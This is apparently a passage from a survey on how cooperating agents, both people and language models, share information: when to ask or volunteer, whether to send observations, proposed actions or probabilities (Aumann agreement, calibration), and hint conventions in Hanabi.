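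Success rates also don't measure the partner's experience. In a first, small study, 12 people each played nine games with one of four kinds of agent. Every game ended in success, whatever the agent's rules, but games with the silent agent took longer. Their step ratio, a measure of game length (lower is better), was 1.86, compared with 1.33 to 1.41 for the agents that could communicate.

After each game, the players rated how useful the agent's information was, how well it used theirs, and how confusing it was. They rated seek-only agents as especially helpful, but found them and the silent agents more confusing than agents that could volunteer information. Seek-only agents may have confused players by making sensible moves for reasons they had never mentioned. Only three people on average rated each kind of agent, so these ratings could easily reflect differences between the people rather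 than the agents.

The researchers replaced this with a larger study that addresses the problem. After two exclusions, 30 people played 12 games each, 360 in total. Everyone played with all four kinds of agent, in a balanced order, and nobody was told that the agents differed. The number of rejected placements was nearly twice as high with one kind of agent (3.64 a game) as with another (1.92). Rejected placements affect the human partner's experience, but a success rate doesn't reflect them, since it counts a successful game with four rejections the same as one with none.

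### When to tell everything

In Einstein Puzzles, every clue uses up a turn. In *AsymPuzl* (Cadet, Koh and Chin, 2025), messages carry no penalty and can be any length. The solution is a row of coloured shapes. Alice sees the shapes in the right order but without their colours, while Bob sees each shape's colour but in a shuffled order. On each turn, an agent can send a message and also correct its own working copy of the row. The pair succeeds when both copies are right.

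If each agent sends everything it has, a puzzle of any size takes two turns. GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 usually did this, and solved every five-piece puzzle. The other models tended to exchange one piece at a time, even though they were free to send everything at once. The weakest two, GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 3.2 11B, often ignored each other's messages and solved no puzzles.

In a revised version from April 2026, Cadet and colleagues tested nine models and gave them more turns. GPT-5 still sent its entire view when the row had 20 pieces, and finished 29 of 30 such puzzles within two turns. Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.3 70B generally sent everything for three or five pieces, but in longer puzzles they asked about a few shapes at a time. Their questions came to include false statements, the errors accumulated, and the agents began to ignore parts of each other's messages. At 20 pieces, Claude 3.5 solved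 80% of puzzles and Llama 3.3 solved none. Shorter messages may have been a symptom of the models' difficulties as well as a cause, since nobody tested whether these models did better when forced to send everything.

Feedback from the game had mixed effects. The table shows the percentage of five-piece puzzles solved in the revised version. Each percentage is based on 30 puzzles.

| Model | No feedback | Told which of its own positions are wrong | Told which of both agents' positions are wrong |
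|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| OSS-120B | 96.7 | 100 | 96.7 |
| Claude 3.5 | 100 | 100 | 76.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.7 | 100 | 43.3 |
| GPT-4o | 40.0 | 63.3 | 30.0 |
| OSS-20B | 20.0 | 56.7 | 23.3 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 3 8B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Telling agents about their own mistakes helped or did no harm, but also telling them about their partner's mistakes often hurt performance. Cadet and colleagues suggest this happens because Alice can't see Bob's working copy, so when she hears that his third position is wrong, she can't tell why and may "correct" something that was right. The size of the effect is uncertain. In the 2025 version, GPT-4o did better with the fullest feedback than with none, though Claude 3.5 did worst with the fullest feedback in both versions. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an agent can disregard information it has no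 use for.

Full disclosure suits this puzzle because Alice and Bob each need every fact the other has, so neither has to guess what is relevant. Cadet and colleagues changed this in one experiment by adding shapes to Alice's view that were not in the solution. With three extra shapes, Claude 3.5's success rate on five-piece puzzles fell from 100% to 23.3%, because it usually treated all its clues as good. GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 stayed at 100% and usually tried to identify the false pieces early. In one game, GPT-5 volunteered and requested information in a single message by listing its shapes and asking Bob to give the colour of each or say that it was "invalid".

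### When there is too much to tell

Suppose one agent has a manual with K yes-or-no entries and its partner needs only one of them. If the agent with the manual has to speak first, it must generally send a number of bits proportional to K. If the partner speaks first, it needs log₂K bits (rounded up) to name the entry, and the reply takes one more. With 64 entries, that is 7 bits instead of about 64, and with 1,024 entries it is 11 instead of about 1,024.

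Chu and Shen (2026) tested this in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* with manuals of 16 and 64 entries and a limit of 64 tokens, the short chunks of text that language models process. Two Qwen3.5 models answered all 100 cases correctly when the partner first said which entry it needed. They got 74 right when the agent with the manual received no question and sent as many entries as would fit, in order. When that agent already knew which entry mattered, they got all 100 right without the partner having to ask.

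A better format can also remove the need to ask. Chu and Shen packed the manual into a compact code of digits and letters so that all 64 entries fitted within the limit. Full disclosure then did as well as asking on all 50 cases. At 1,024 entries, the coded manual fitted into a larger limit of 256 tokens, but the larger Qwen model found the right entry in only 22 of 25 cases, compared with all 25 when the partner asked first. It also got all 25 from the full manual when Chu and Shen allowed it eight times as much reasoning. The proof that free broadcasting can never hurt a team assumes that the listener can use everything it hears, and here the model needed much more reasoning to do that.

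A rule that tells agents to ask first depends on them asking, which they can fail to do. A smaller model, Gemma 4 E4B, left out the question in 32 of 50 exchanges, although the procedure was designed around it. It got 35 cases right, compared with 37 when the entries were sent without a request.

### Newer tests

More recent puzzle studies have not repeated the four-way comparison in Einstein Puzzles. *PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, 2026) gave pairs of GPT-4o agents four tasks in which information was split between the partners, such as guiding a partner who can move across a map but can't see it. The pairs succeeded in 60.5% of 400 conversations, but all of them could both volunteer information and ask for it, so the result doesn't show which works better.

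*Sanzaru* (Li, An and Du, 2026) tested seven newer models on a harder version of the problem, in which three agents defuse a bomb. One sees the bomb but can't hear, one has the manual but can only gesture, and one can cut the wires but can't see. A wrong cut ends the game, so guessing is much riskier than in Einstein Puzzles. Success rates ranged from 20% to 86%. In 54% of the lost games, an agent didn't share a fact with a teammate who needed it, for example by describing the bomb to the agent with the cutters but not to the one with the manual. These omissions did not necessarily cause the losses, and language models did most of the work of labelling them. Still, the result suggests that newer models misjudge who needs to know what, even when their instructions spell out each teammate's role.

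*Ask on Demand* (2026) reports gains from asking in a more practical setting. It concerns agents that work on the same task in parallel, each making discoveries that the others can't see. Systems that share summaries in advance have to guess which details will matter later. In the paper's system, an agent asks when it needs something, and a small trained model decides whether the request is worth the resources it would use. If so, the system searches the other agents' histories and has a suitable agent reply. On two benchmarks, AppWorld and WebShop, the agents did better than when working independently, and used less computation than existing ways of sharing.

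Research on human teams, by contrast, favors volunteering information. *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review of teams that mix people with software agents, discusses experiments in which a pilot, a navigator and a sensor operator flew a simulated drone. Effective teams in this task volunteer more information than they request, which the review takes as a sign that they can anticipate each other's needs. Teams with a software agent in one of the three roles performed as well as novice human teams but volunteered less, and both did worse than teams with an expert member. A crew that knows the job can tell what the navigator will want next, whereas the provide-only agents in Einstein Puzzles often couldn't tell what their partner had already heard.

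## Should a message report an observation, a proposed action or a probability?

Ana can tell Ben about the north road by reporting what she saw ("a tree is down"), proposing an action ("go south") or stating a probability ("there is a 20% chance that it's open"). In the original road game the choice makes no difference, because Ana knows the state of the road and any of these messages can tell Ben which way to drive. The choice matters when Ana and Ben each have only part of the evidence.

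As a rule, Ana should send the observation if it is short and Ben can use it. Otherwise, a probability usually gives him more information than a proposed action, but only if he can rely on the number.

### What each message costs and loses

Reporting an observation loses no information, but the report can be long, and the partner may not be able to use it. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives medical examples. A doctor notices a patient's mood or smell, which is hard to encode for a diagnostic program, while the program has learned from far more data than the doctor could read. The law may also forbid a hospital to share its records.

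A proposed action is much shorter than an observation. Naming one of m actions takes about log₂m bits, however much the speaker knows. But it leaves out how sure the speaker is, and that can make it useless. The following example adapts one from Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*. Suppose the north road has two lanes and is passable if either is open. Ana sees only the left lane and Ben only the right. Both lanes are blocked with probability 0.16, and each of the other three combinations has probability 0.28. The team wants to go north whenever the road is passable and south otherwise.

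If the left lane is open, Ana knows that north is right. If it is blocked, the road is still passable with probability 0.28/0.44, or 64%, so she proposes north either way and Ben learns nothing from her proposal. He favours north for the same reason, so they make the wrong choice on 16% of days. If Ana states her probability, which is either 100% or 64%, Ben can work out what she saw and check it against his own lane, and they choose correctly every day. Saying "The left lane is blocked" would work equally well without taking more words than the proposal.

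A proposed action also depends on what the speaker thinks the team needs. In the original road game, if Ana thought the north road had a 50% chance of being open, she would propose going south, because going north would be worth 5 on average and the detour 6. But if the detour is worth only 3 today and only Ben knows this, he should go north. Ana's 50% estimate would be useful to him in either case.

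The length of a probability message depends on the number of possible outcomes and the precision of the probabilities, not on the amount of evidence behind them. The message omits that evidence. If Ana and Ben both report 80%, the recipient can't tell from these messages alone whether they have independent reasons or read the same road sign.

### The chained-parity model

Shi and colleagues built a model in which exchanging probabilities works and exchanging actions fails. It has K hidden bits, b₁ to b_K, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Ana sees the odd-numbered bits and Ben sees the even-numbered ones. They have to choose between two actions, 0 and 1, one of which is correct.

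The bits matter only through their running products, or *prefix parities*:

S_j = b₁ × b₂ × … × b_j.

S_j is +1 if an even number of the first j bits are −1, and −1 otherwise. The probability that action 1 is correct is

p* = 1/2 + α₁S₁ + α₂S₂ + … + α_K S_K,

where the weights α₁ to α_K are positive and add up to less than 1/2. Ana knows S₁, but every later parity depends on bits from both agents. Shi and colleagues intend this as a simple picture of reasoning in which each step builds on the one before.

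Suppose the agents exchange probabilities and Ana goes first. All the parities after S₁ contain b₂, which she can't see and which is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so from her point of view they average out to zero. She therefore states p₁ = 1/2 + α₁S₁. Ben works out S₁ from her number, multiplies it by b₂ to get S₂, and states p₂ = p₁ + α₂S₂. Ana works out S₂, multiplies it by b₃, and so on. In round k the speaker states

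p_k = p_{k−1} + α_k S_k.

Each round k adds one parity and reduces the expected squared error by α_k². After K rounds, the stated probability equals p* and the expected squared error is the same as it would be with full information.

This works only if different sets of parities always produce different numbers. *A Note on Prediction Markets* (2017) gives the general principle that an expert's probability reveals all her private information if each possible observation would lead her to a different number.

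Now suppose that they exchange proposed actions, and that α₁ is greater than α₂. Ana proposes action 1 if b₁ is +1 and action 0 if it is −1. Ben learns b₁ from this, and his probability for action 1 becomes

1/2 + b₁(α₁ + α₂b₂).

The bracket is positive whichever value b₂ has, so Ben always proposes the same action as Ana. She could have predicted that, so she learns nothing about b₂, and without b₂ she can't use b₃. They both repeat their proposals, and neither learns anything beyond the first bit, however long they continue.

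### Three bits worked through

In this example, K = 3 and the weights are 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. The table covers the four equally likely cases in which b₁ is +1. If b₁ is −1, the probabilities and the actions are reversed.

| b₂ | b₃ | S₂ | S₃ | Probability that action 1 is correct | Better action | Choice after exchanging actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
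| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0.45 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0.65 | 1 | 1 |

Agents that exchange proposed actions choose wrongly in the third row, which occurs a quarter of the time. Agents that exchange probabilities get that row right. Ana says 0.70, Ben says 0.55, Ana then says 0.45, and they switch to action 0.

The mistake lowers accuracy only slightly, though, because the two choices in the third row are almost equally likely to be correct. Averaged over the four rows, the choice is correct 70% of the time after exchanging actions and 72.5% after exchanging probabilities.

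The model also gives no reason to prefer probabilities to observations. With three bits, Ben could send b₂ itself, and Ana would then know everything. Probabilities may also have to be very precise. If the weights are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, the seventh message can take 128 values, which is too many for a speaker who rounds to whole percentages.

Shi and colleagues tested the theory on a 30-bit version using small transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models. Over five rounds, error fell as predicted for the networks that exchanged probabilities, but stopped falling for those that exchanged actions.

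### Calibration in a conversation

The derivation assumes that each speaker states exactly the right probability given what they know. A weaker requirement is that the speaker is *calibrated*. If Ben is calibrated, then on the days when he says there is a 70% chance that the road is open, it is open 70% of the time. Formally, for a stated distribution p̂ and every action a,

Pr(a is correct | p̂) = p̂(a).

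A speaker can be calibrated and still ignore what a partner has said. Suppose that on each of 100 days Ben gives a 60% chance that a road is open, and it is open on 60 of them. Ana gives her own estimate just before him each day. On 50 of the days she says 80%, and the road is open on 40 of those. On the other 50 she says 40%, and it is open on 20. Ben is calibrated, but his estimates would have been more accurate if he had repeated Ana's.

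*Conversation calibration* rules this out. The first forecast must be calibrated, and each later one must remain accurate when we also sort the cases by what the partner said just before:

Pr(a is correct | p̂_k, p̂_{k−1}) = p̂_k(a).

Ben fails this test because, after Ana has said 80%, his 60% is too low.

Language models are often overconfident. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026), every group of language-model agents was more confident than accurate on average before the agents exchanged any messages. The researchers chose statements likely to cause disagreement, so the models may do better on ordinary questions.

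Overconfidence does harm because the listener gives the speaker's evidence too much weight. Suppose the north road is equally likely to be open or blocked. Ana's evidence justifies a 60% chance that it is open, and Ben's separate evidence justifies 25%. Together, their evidence gives 33%, so Ben should take the detour. If Ana says 90%, Ben arrives at 75% and goes north.

Deference to the previous speaker can hide evidence altogether. Shi and colleagues put both faults into one formula. If the right probability is p_k and the previous speaker said p_{k−1}, the biased speaker reports

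p̂_k = 1/2 + c(p_k − 1/2) + λ(p_{k−1} − 1/2).

The number c is above 1 for an overconfident speaker and below 1 for an underconfident one, and λ measures how far the speaker leans towards the previous report.

In the third row of the table, Ana says 0.70 and Ben should say 0.55. Suppose Ben has little confidence in his own view and defers heavily to Ana's, with c = 0.5 and λ = 1. He then reports 0.5 + 0.025 + 0.20 = 0.725. Ana knows that an unbiased partner would say either 0.55 or 0.85, so she assumes he meant the nearer number, 0.85, and concludes that b₂ is +1. After adding her own b₃, she gets 0.95, but the right answer is 0.45.

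A program can learn to correct this from a record of past conversations and their outcomes. After Ana has said 0.70 and Ben 0.725, action 1 is correct 55% of the time, so the program can learn to replace 0.725 with 0.55. Shi and colleagues proved that, with enough data and an accurate previous message, this correction recovers the right probability for any λ and any c above 0. The program generally needs both messages, because the meaning of Ben's number can depend on what Ana said before it. If c is 0, Ben's report contains none of his own evidence, and no correction can recover it.

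### Testing the messages on mazes

Shi and colleagues then tried the three approaches on 6 × 6 mazes, a task from an earlier benchmark. Each maze has one route from the top left corner to the bottom right, and each agent sees a different half of the cells. The agents exchange messages for up to four rounds before each move, and they fail the maze if they make one wrong move.

The first experiments used small transformers trained for the task, with a new network in each round so that any improvement had to come through the messages. The share of mazes solved rose steadily over the four rounds when agents sent probabilities, but stagnated when they sent actions. In one maze, the first agent gave moving right a 49% chance of being correct and moving down 39%. Its partner replied with 89% for down, which was correct, and the first agent then raised its own probability for down to 99%. If the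 first agent had sent only an action, its message would have been "right", with no indication of its uncertainty.

When Shi and colleagues deliberately distorted the probabilities, performance got worse from round to round. A correction based only on the current message recovered much of the loss for networks with distorted confidence alone. If the networks were also biased towards the previous report, a correction based on the current and previous messages recovered nearly all of it.

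The language models were GPT-5, GPT-4.1-mini and the nano and mini versions of GPT-5.4, and each made ten attempts at 30 mazes. When simply asked for probabilities instead of actions, GPT-4.1-mini improved only slightly, and the other three did the same or worse.

Shi and colleagues fitted the correction program on 100 other mazes. After four rounds, it had at least doubled the success rate of each of the four models compared with using raw stated probabilities, but the models still solved far fewer mazes than the trained transformers.

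Part of this gain had little to do with sharing information. The correct move was down or right 97% of the time, because every route runs from the top left to the bottom right. Shi and colleagues tried a crude rule that replaced any forecast favouring up or left with 50% for down and 50% for right. For GPT-5.4-nano, this rule worked about as well as the correction program. For GPT-5, the program did slightly better after several rounds, which is modest evidence that it had learned more than to favour down and right.

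An alternative is to run the model ten times and use the share of runs that choose each move as that move's probability. This helped GPT-4.1-mini about as much as the correction did, but took roughly ten times as much computation. It did not help GPT-5.4-nano, whose repeated answers tended to agree even when they were wrong.

Shi and colleagues also let GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano send their full responses, and both then solved almost no mazes, even though GPT-5.4-nano could solve more than 85% when it saw the whole grid. This experiment doesn't show whether sending probabilities works better than sending a plain copy of the map, because the responses contained whatever the model happened to write, and the instructions told it to hurry. Each agent saw only 18 cells and could have copied them into one short message, but Shi and colleagues do not report requiring this.

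### Aumann's theorem and its successors

The theory behind these exchanges began with Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). He considered two people with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before they see any evidence. He proved that if their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if they are based on quite different evidence.

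The proof uses all the situations that Ana and Ben's common knowledge does not rule out. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ana's probability for the event is q₁ and Ben's is q₂. Anything Ana might have seen in those situations would lead her to q₁, so the probability of the event across all of them is q₁. By the same argument, it is also q₂. The event has only one probability across those situations, so q₁ equals q₂.

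In Aumann's example, two people toss a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. Once they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many times the other has tossed the coin, one exchange may not be enough, since 2/3 could also come from three heads and a tail. They then have to keep revising and exchanging their numbers until the numbers match.

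*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proved that such exchanges always end in agreement if each person has finitely many possible observations. The two may repeat the same conflicting probabilities for many rounds before either changes. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* showed that approximate agreement needn't take long. Two agents can come within ε of each other with probability 1 − δ by exchanging at most on the order of 1/(δε²) two-bit messages, however much each of them knows.

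These results assume ideal Bayesian reasoners, who share a correct prior and update it perfectly. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces this assumption with a weaker condition, conversation calibration, for agents that make many predictions over time. An ideal Bayesian satisfies the condition automatically, and a program can adjust an existing model to satisfy it. The predictions of two agents that satisfy it come within ε of each other after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of days. For agreement within 0.1 on 90% of days, the limit is 1,000 rounds. This is the worst case, and the predictions improve as the conversation goes on. If the agents instead exchange their preferred actions, and agreement means that each considers the other's choice nearly as good as its own, the limit is 100 rounds.

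### When agreement leaves information unshared

Faster agreement is not necessarily better. In the chained-parity model, agents that exchange actions agree immediately, having shared only one bit.

Agents that exchange probabilities can also fail to learn what they need from each other. In a simple example from an online review of *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Ana and Ben each roll a fair die in secret and want to know whether they rolled the same number. Whatever they rolled, each puts the probability of a match at 1/6. They agree from the start, and can repeat "1/6" forever without learning anything. If Ana told Ben what she rolled, he would know whether their numbers matched.

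Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare in a mathematical sense, because almost any small change to the probabilities removes them. With slightly uneven dice, whose six faces have probabilities from 16.4% to 17.0%, the speaker reports a different probability for each roll, so the first message reveals the roll. But this works only if the speaker reports tenths of a percent, so such cases are more common among agents that round their numbers than the theorem suggests.

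The same review shows what happens when evidence may overlap. A coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and it lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. Someone tosses it twice. Ana and Ben each see one toss chosen at random, and neither knows which toss the other saw. Both see heads, so each is 90% sure that the coin favours heads. When Ana tells Ben how sure she is, he should raise his own estimate only to about 94%, because she may have seen the same toss. If they also said which toss they saw, they would settle on 90% if it was the same one and 99% if they had seen different ones.

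Whether agents who agree have also pooled their information depends on how knowing one fact changes the value of another. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, distinguish *substitutes* from *complements*. Two facts are substitutes if knowing one makes the other less valuable, like two readings of the same thermometer, and complements if knowing one makes the other more valuable, like two halves of a password. Frongillo and colleagues proved that if the agents' information meets a strict version of the substitutes condition, agents who nearly agree have beliefs close to those they would have if they shared everything. Kong (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, proved a similar result for agents whose private information is independent once the outcome is known.

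In the standard example of complements, each agent sees one of two random bits, and they must say whether the bits match. Alone, each agent can only assign a match probability 1/2. The chained-parity model avoids this problem because S₁ has its own weight, so the first probability Ana reports reveals b₁. If that weight were zero, both agents would report 1/2 in every round, and exchanging probabilities would fail as well.

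In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina and colleagues found a less strict condition for agents that need not be perfect Bayesians. Roughly, whenever some formula based on both agents' facts beats a constant guess, at least one agent must be able to beat that guess slightly using its own facts. The matching-bits problem fails this condition. They also proved that, whatever their prior, ideal Bayesians who reach agreement do at least as well as the best linear formula, which multiplies each fact by a fixed weight and adds the results. No linear formula beats a constant guess on the matching-bits problem, so this result doesn't guarantee that the agents will beat one either.

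Agents that exchange only their preferred actions can do very badly. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of games that includes this one. Ana and Ben each receive a random digit, and the team must name the last digit of the sum. The reward for a correct answer is slightly larger when the answer is 0. Since each player knows only their own digit, all ten answers seem equally likely to them, so both propose 0. They agree at once, never change their minds and are right one time in ten. If Ana told Ben her digit, they would always be right.

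In another of their games, Ana and Ben receive numbers from 1 to 10 that differ by at most one, and in each round they guess whether the numbers are equal. For a player with a number from 2 to 9, "different" is the better guess, because the partner's number could be one higher or one lower. A player with 1 or 10 has only one possible neighbour, so "equal" is the better guess. Suppose both have 5. Both say "different", which tells each of them that the other doesn't have 1 or 10. They say it again, which rules out 2 and 9, and so on. By the fifth round only 5 and 6 remain and both switch to "equal", so they would have been wrong if they had stopped when they first agreed.

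A much better message is whether the number is odd or even. Numbers that differ by at most one are equal exactly when both are odd or both are even, so one bit from each agent always gives the right answer. This message contains only the part of the observation that matters for the decision, and is neither an action nor a probability. Finding such a message is hard in general, but when a short, useful exchange exists, a polynomial-time method from Bedaywi and colleagues finds an exchange with nearly the same payoff. That exchange can be exponentially longer than the shortest one, but its length doesn't depend on the number of possible observations.

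## How do players share information when hints are rationed?

In the examples so far, agents could word messages however they liked, and only a penalty for sending them, if anything, discouraged their use. The card game Hanabi limits both what players can say in a hint and how many hints they can give, which makes it a popular test of cooperation. Players share one score. They hold their cards facing outwards, so each player can see every hand except their own.

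The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team builds one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for each card it places, so the maximum is 25. On each turn a player can:

- play a card, which costs the team one of its three lives if the card doesn't fit on a stack;
- discard a card, which recovers a hint token;
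- give a hint, which uses one of the team's eight tokens.

To give a hint, a player names one colour or one rank (the number on a card) and points out every matching card in one teammate's hand, as in "these two are blue". At least one card has to match. The game ends at the third mistake, often with a score of 0, or one round after the deck runs out.

Five players hold four cards each, which leaves 30 to draw. They can therefore play or discard at most 35 cards, and a perfect score requires playing 25. That leaves at most ten discards and so at most 18 hints, not counting the bonus token that some rules give for completing a colour. Fully identifying a card takes two hints, one for its colour and one for its rank. There aren't enough hints to do that for every card, so good teams need each hint to convey more information.

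### Meaning beyond the literal content

Suppose Ben knows from earlier hints that one of his cards is red or blue and isn't a 1. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so he can play the card only if it is a red 2 or a blue 4. After he subtracts the cards he can see elsewhere, eight possible cards remain, three of them playable. Taken literally, the hints give him a 37.5% chance of success. But if Ana has just hinted at this card, and they have a convention of hinting only at playable cards, Ben can safely play it.

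The card in this example comes from *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026), which uses such calculations to detect conventions. For every card played, the paper calculates the probability of failure from the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. The gap is the average predicted probability minus the actual failure rate. The paper proves that this gap averages zero if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only what the game has revealed, and the partner's choice of hint carries no information beyond its literal content.

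In 425 two-player games between people on the website hanab.live, 31.4% of plays would be expected to fail if hints were taken literally, but only 5.3% did. Caution alone doesn't explain the difference, because 15.6% would have failed even if players had chosen the card with the lowest literal risk on each of those turns. The site's community publishes and teaches a system of conventions, so these were not casual players. The gap can't identify which convention a pair used, because a partner who just tends to hint at playable cards will also produce a gap.

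### One hint, four instructions

Cox and colleagues designed a much more efficient convention for five players in *How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display* (2015). They borrowed it from a puzzle in which five people wear red or blue hats and take turns guessing their own colours. The first person guesses "blue" if she sees an odd number of blue hats and "red" if she sees an even number. She is right only half the time, but everyone else can work out their own colour from her guess and the hats they see.

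In the Hanabi version, each hand has a number from 0 to 7 instead of a hat colour. The number stands for the action its owner should take, and a fixed list of priorities determines it. A playable 5 comes first, then the playable card of lowest rank, then the discard of a card the team no longer needs, and so on. Everyone knows the list, so everyone can work out the number of any hand they can see. The same eight numbers also stand for eight kinds of hint:

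| Number | Recommended action | Hint that sends this number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Play card 1 | A rank, to the next player |
| 1 | Play card 2 | A rank, to the second player along |
| 2 | Play card 3 | A rank, to the third |
| 3 | Play card 4 | A rank, to the fourth |
| 4 | Discard card 1 | A colour, to the next player |
| 5 | Discard card 2 | A colour, to the second player along |
| 6 | Discard card 3 | A colour, to the third |
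| 7 | Discard card 4 | A colour, to the fourth |

Suppose Ana is giving the hint and Ben, Cara, Dev and Eli sit after her in that order. Their numbers are 3, 5, 0 and 6. Ana adds them to get 14, then divides by 8 to get a remainder of 6. She therefore gives Dev a colour hint. Any colour in his hand will do, so this kind of hint is always available.

Cara can see that Ben's number is 3, Dev's is 0 and Eli's is 6, which add up to 9. She subtracts this from Ana's 6 and gets −3, then adds 8 to bring it back into the range from 0 to 7. Her number is 5, so she should discard her second card. The others do the same:

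| Listener | Sum of the three numbers they see | 6 minus that sum, modulo 8 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 11 | 3 | Play card 4 |
| Cara | 9 | 5 | Discard card 2 |
| Dev | 14 | 0 | Play card 1 |
| Eli | 8 | 6 | Discard card 3 |

A choice among eight kinds of hint carries only 3 bits, yet each of the four listeners learns 3 bits about their own hand. This works because each listener already knows the other three listeners' numbers and is missing only their own.

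Recommendations can go out of date. If Ben and Cara both hold a red 2, Ana's hint may lead both of them to play it, and Cara's will fail because Ben has already played his. The players therefore follow a recommendation to play if nobody has played a card since the hint. If someone has played one card since then, they follow it only if the team has made fewer than two mistakes. In a million simulated games, this strategy averaged 23.00 points.

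Cox and colleagues scored even higher with a second strategy, which uses the number to narrow down what a particular card could be instead of to recommend an action. It averaged 24.68 and reached 25 in about three games out of four, while players who cheated by looking at their own cards averaged 24.87. Facts about a card stay true after somebody else plays, which gives them an advantage over recommendations. But this strategy requires every player to keep a table of possibilities for every card, which is hard without a computer.

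### When one player doesn't know the code

Suppose Dev has never heard of the code. Ana gives him a colour hint that happens to point to his second card. She means that he should play his first card, but if he thinks people hint at cards they want played, he will play the second. A newcomer in Ben's seat would think the hint wasn't for him and would miss the instruction to play his fourth card.

It is worse if the newcomer gives the hint. Suppose a newcomer in Ana's seat innocently points out Ben's 1s. That is a rank hint to the next player, so the others read it as 0 instead of 6. The error shifts every listener's result by the same amount, so all four take the wrong action. Ben discards his second card, Cara discards her fourth, Dev plays his third and Eli plays his first.

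Ordinary conventions can also mislead when only one partner follows them. Fukushima and colleagues analysed about 2,000 games between people and one of three computer programs. One program, Full, chose hints according to what it wanted the person to do, while another, Outer, gave informative hints without such a plan. Taken literally, the hints left a similar risk that the cards people played would fail (38.5% with Full and 40.6% with Outer), but 14.4% of the plays failed with Full and 34.4% with Outer. The difference persisted among people who had played with both programs. One explanation is that people read an intention into Outer's hints when there was none, though the difference alone can't prove this.

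### Earlier remedies: other-play and off-belief learning

Researchers usually trained Hanabi agents through *self-play*, in which an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. Such agents tend to develop private codes. For example, *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) describes two agents that use a hint of "blue" to mean "play your leftmost card". The code fails when one of them plays with an agent from another training run. *Zero-shot coordination* is the problem of working well with such a partner at the first meeting.

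Hu and colleagues proposed a remedy in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020). The game with Ana's red and white flags shows why it was needed. Two codes earn 8.8 each, and mixing them up earns 4.2. If Ana and Ben learn separately and each settles on a code at random, they average 6.5, which is less than the 7 they would get by ignoring the flags. Other-play works as follows:

1. The designer lists the relabellings that leave the game unchanged. With the flags, there is only the swap of red and white, besides leaving them as they are. In Hanabi there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to arrange the colours.
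2. In each training game, the program picks one of these relabellings at random and applies it to one partner's view.
3. The agents learn the joint policy with the best average payoff over all the relabellings.

In symbols, they maximise the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over the relabellings φ, where J is the team's expected payoff and π₁ and π₂ are the partners' policies. Either flag code now averages 6.5, so the agents learn to ignore the flags and go north. In Hanabi, giving "blue" a special meaning no longer helps. Conventions about ranks can still work, because swapping the 1s and the 5s would change the game. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) points out that the designer has to know the relabellings in advance, which is a weakness because finding them is computationally hard.

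*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) controls what an agent may infer from its partner's past actions, without needing such a list. In one small game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob is asked to name it. Alice can end the game for 1 point, switch a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal too. Bob then gains 10 points for a right answer, loses 10 for a wrong one, or gains 0.5 for declining to guess.

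At level 1, the agents interpret past actions as if their partner had chosen them at random, so Bob learns nothing from the light. Guessing would earn 0 on average, so he declines and takes 0.5. Alice expects this, so she values using the light at 0.5, ending the game at 1, and removing the wall at 10 − 5 = 5, and she removes the wall. They could have earned 10 by using the light as a code, but only if both had known the code.

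From level 2 up, the agents interpret past actions as those of a partner one level below. A level-1 Hanabi player will often hint at a card because the hint shows that it is playable. A level-2 player can therefore guess that a newly hinted card is playable even when the hint doesn't prove it. Separate training runs with the same starting assumption provably arrive at the same policy, so agents can read this extra meaning into hints without inventing private codes. Even at level 1, where agents use no conventions, pairs scored 20.92.

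Fukushima and colleagues found that the literal risk of the cards these agents played rose from 7.8% at level 1 to 15.4% at level 2, while their failures fell from 6.3% to 3.0%. Further levels brought them only slightly closer to people. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) compared the agents with human players situation by situation. On the conventions that people and agents shared, level 5 was not significantly more human-like than level 2. The main difference came from a rare human trick, in which a hint touches one card but leads the partner to play another. After such colour hints, people's failure rate was 61 percentage points below the literal prediction, compared with 14 points for level 5. Yet level 5 averaged 24.16 points and the people 18.52, so using more conventions doesn't necessarily mean scoring higher.

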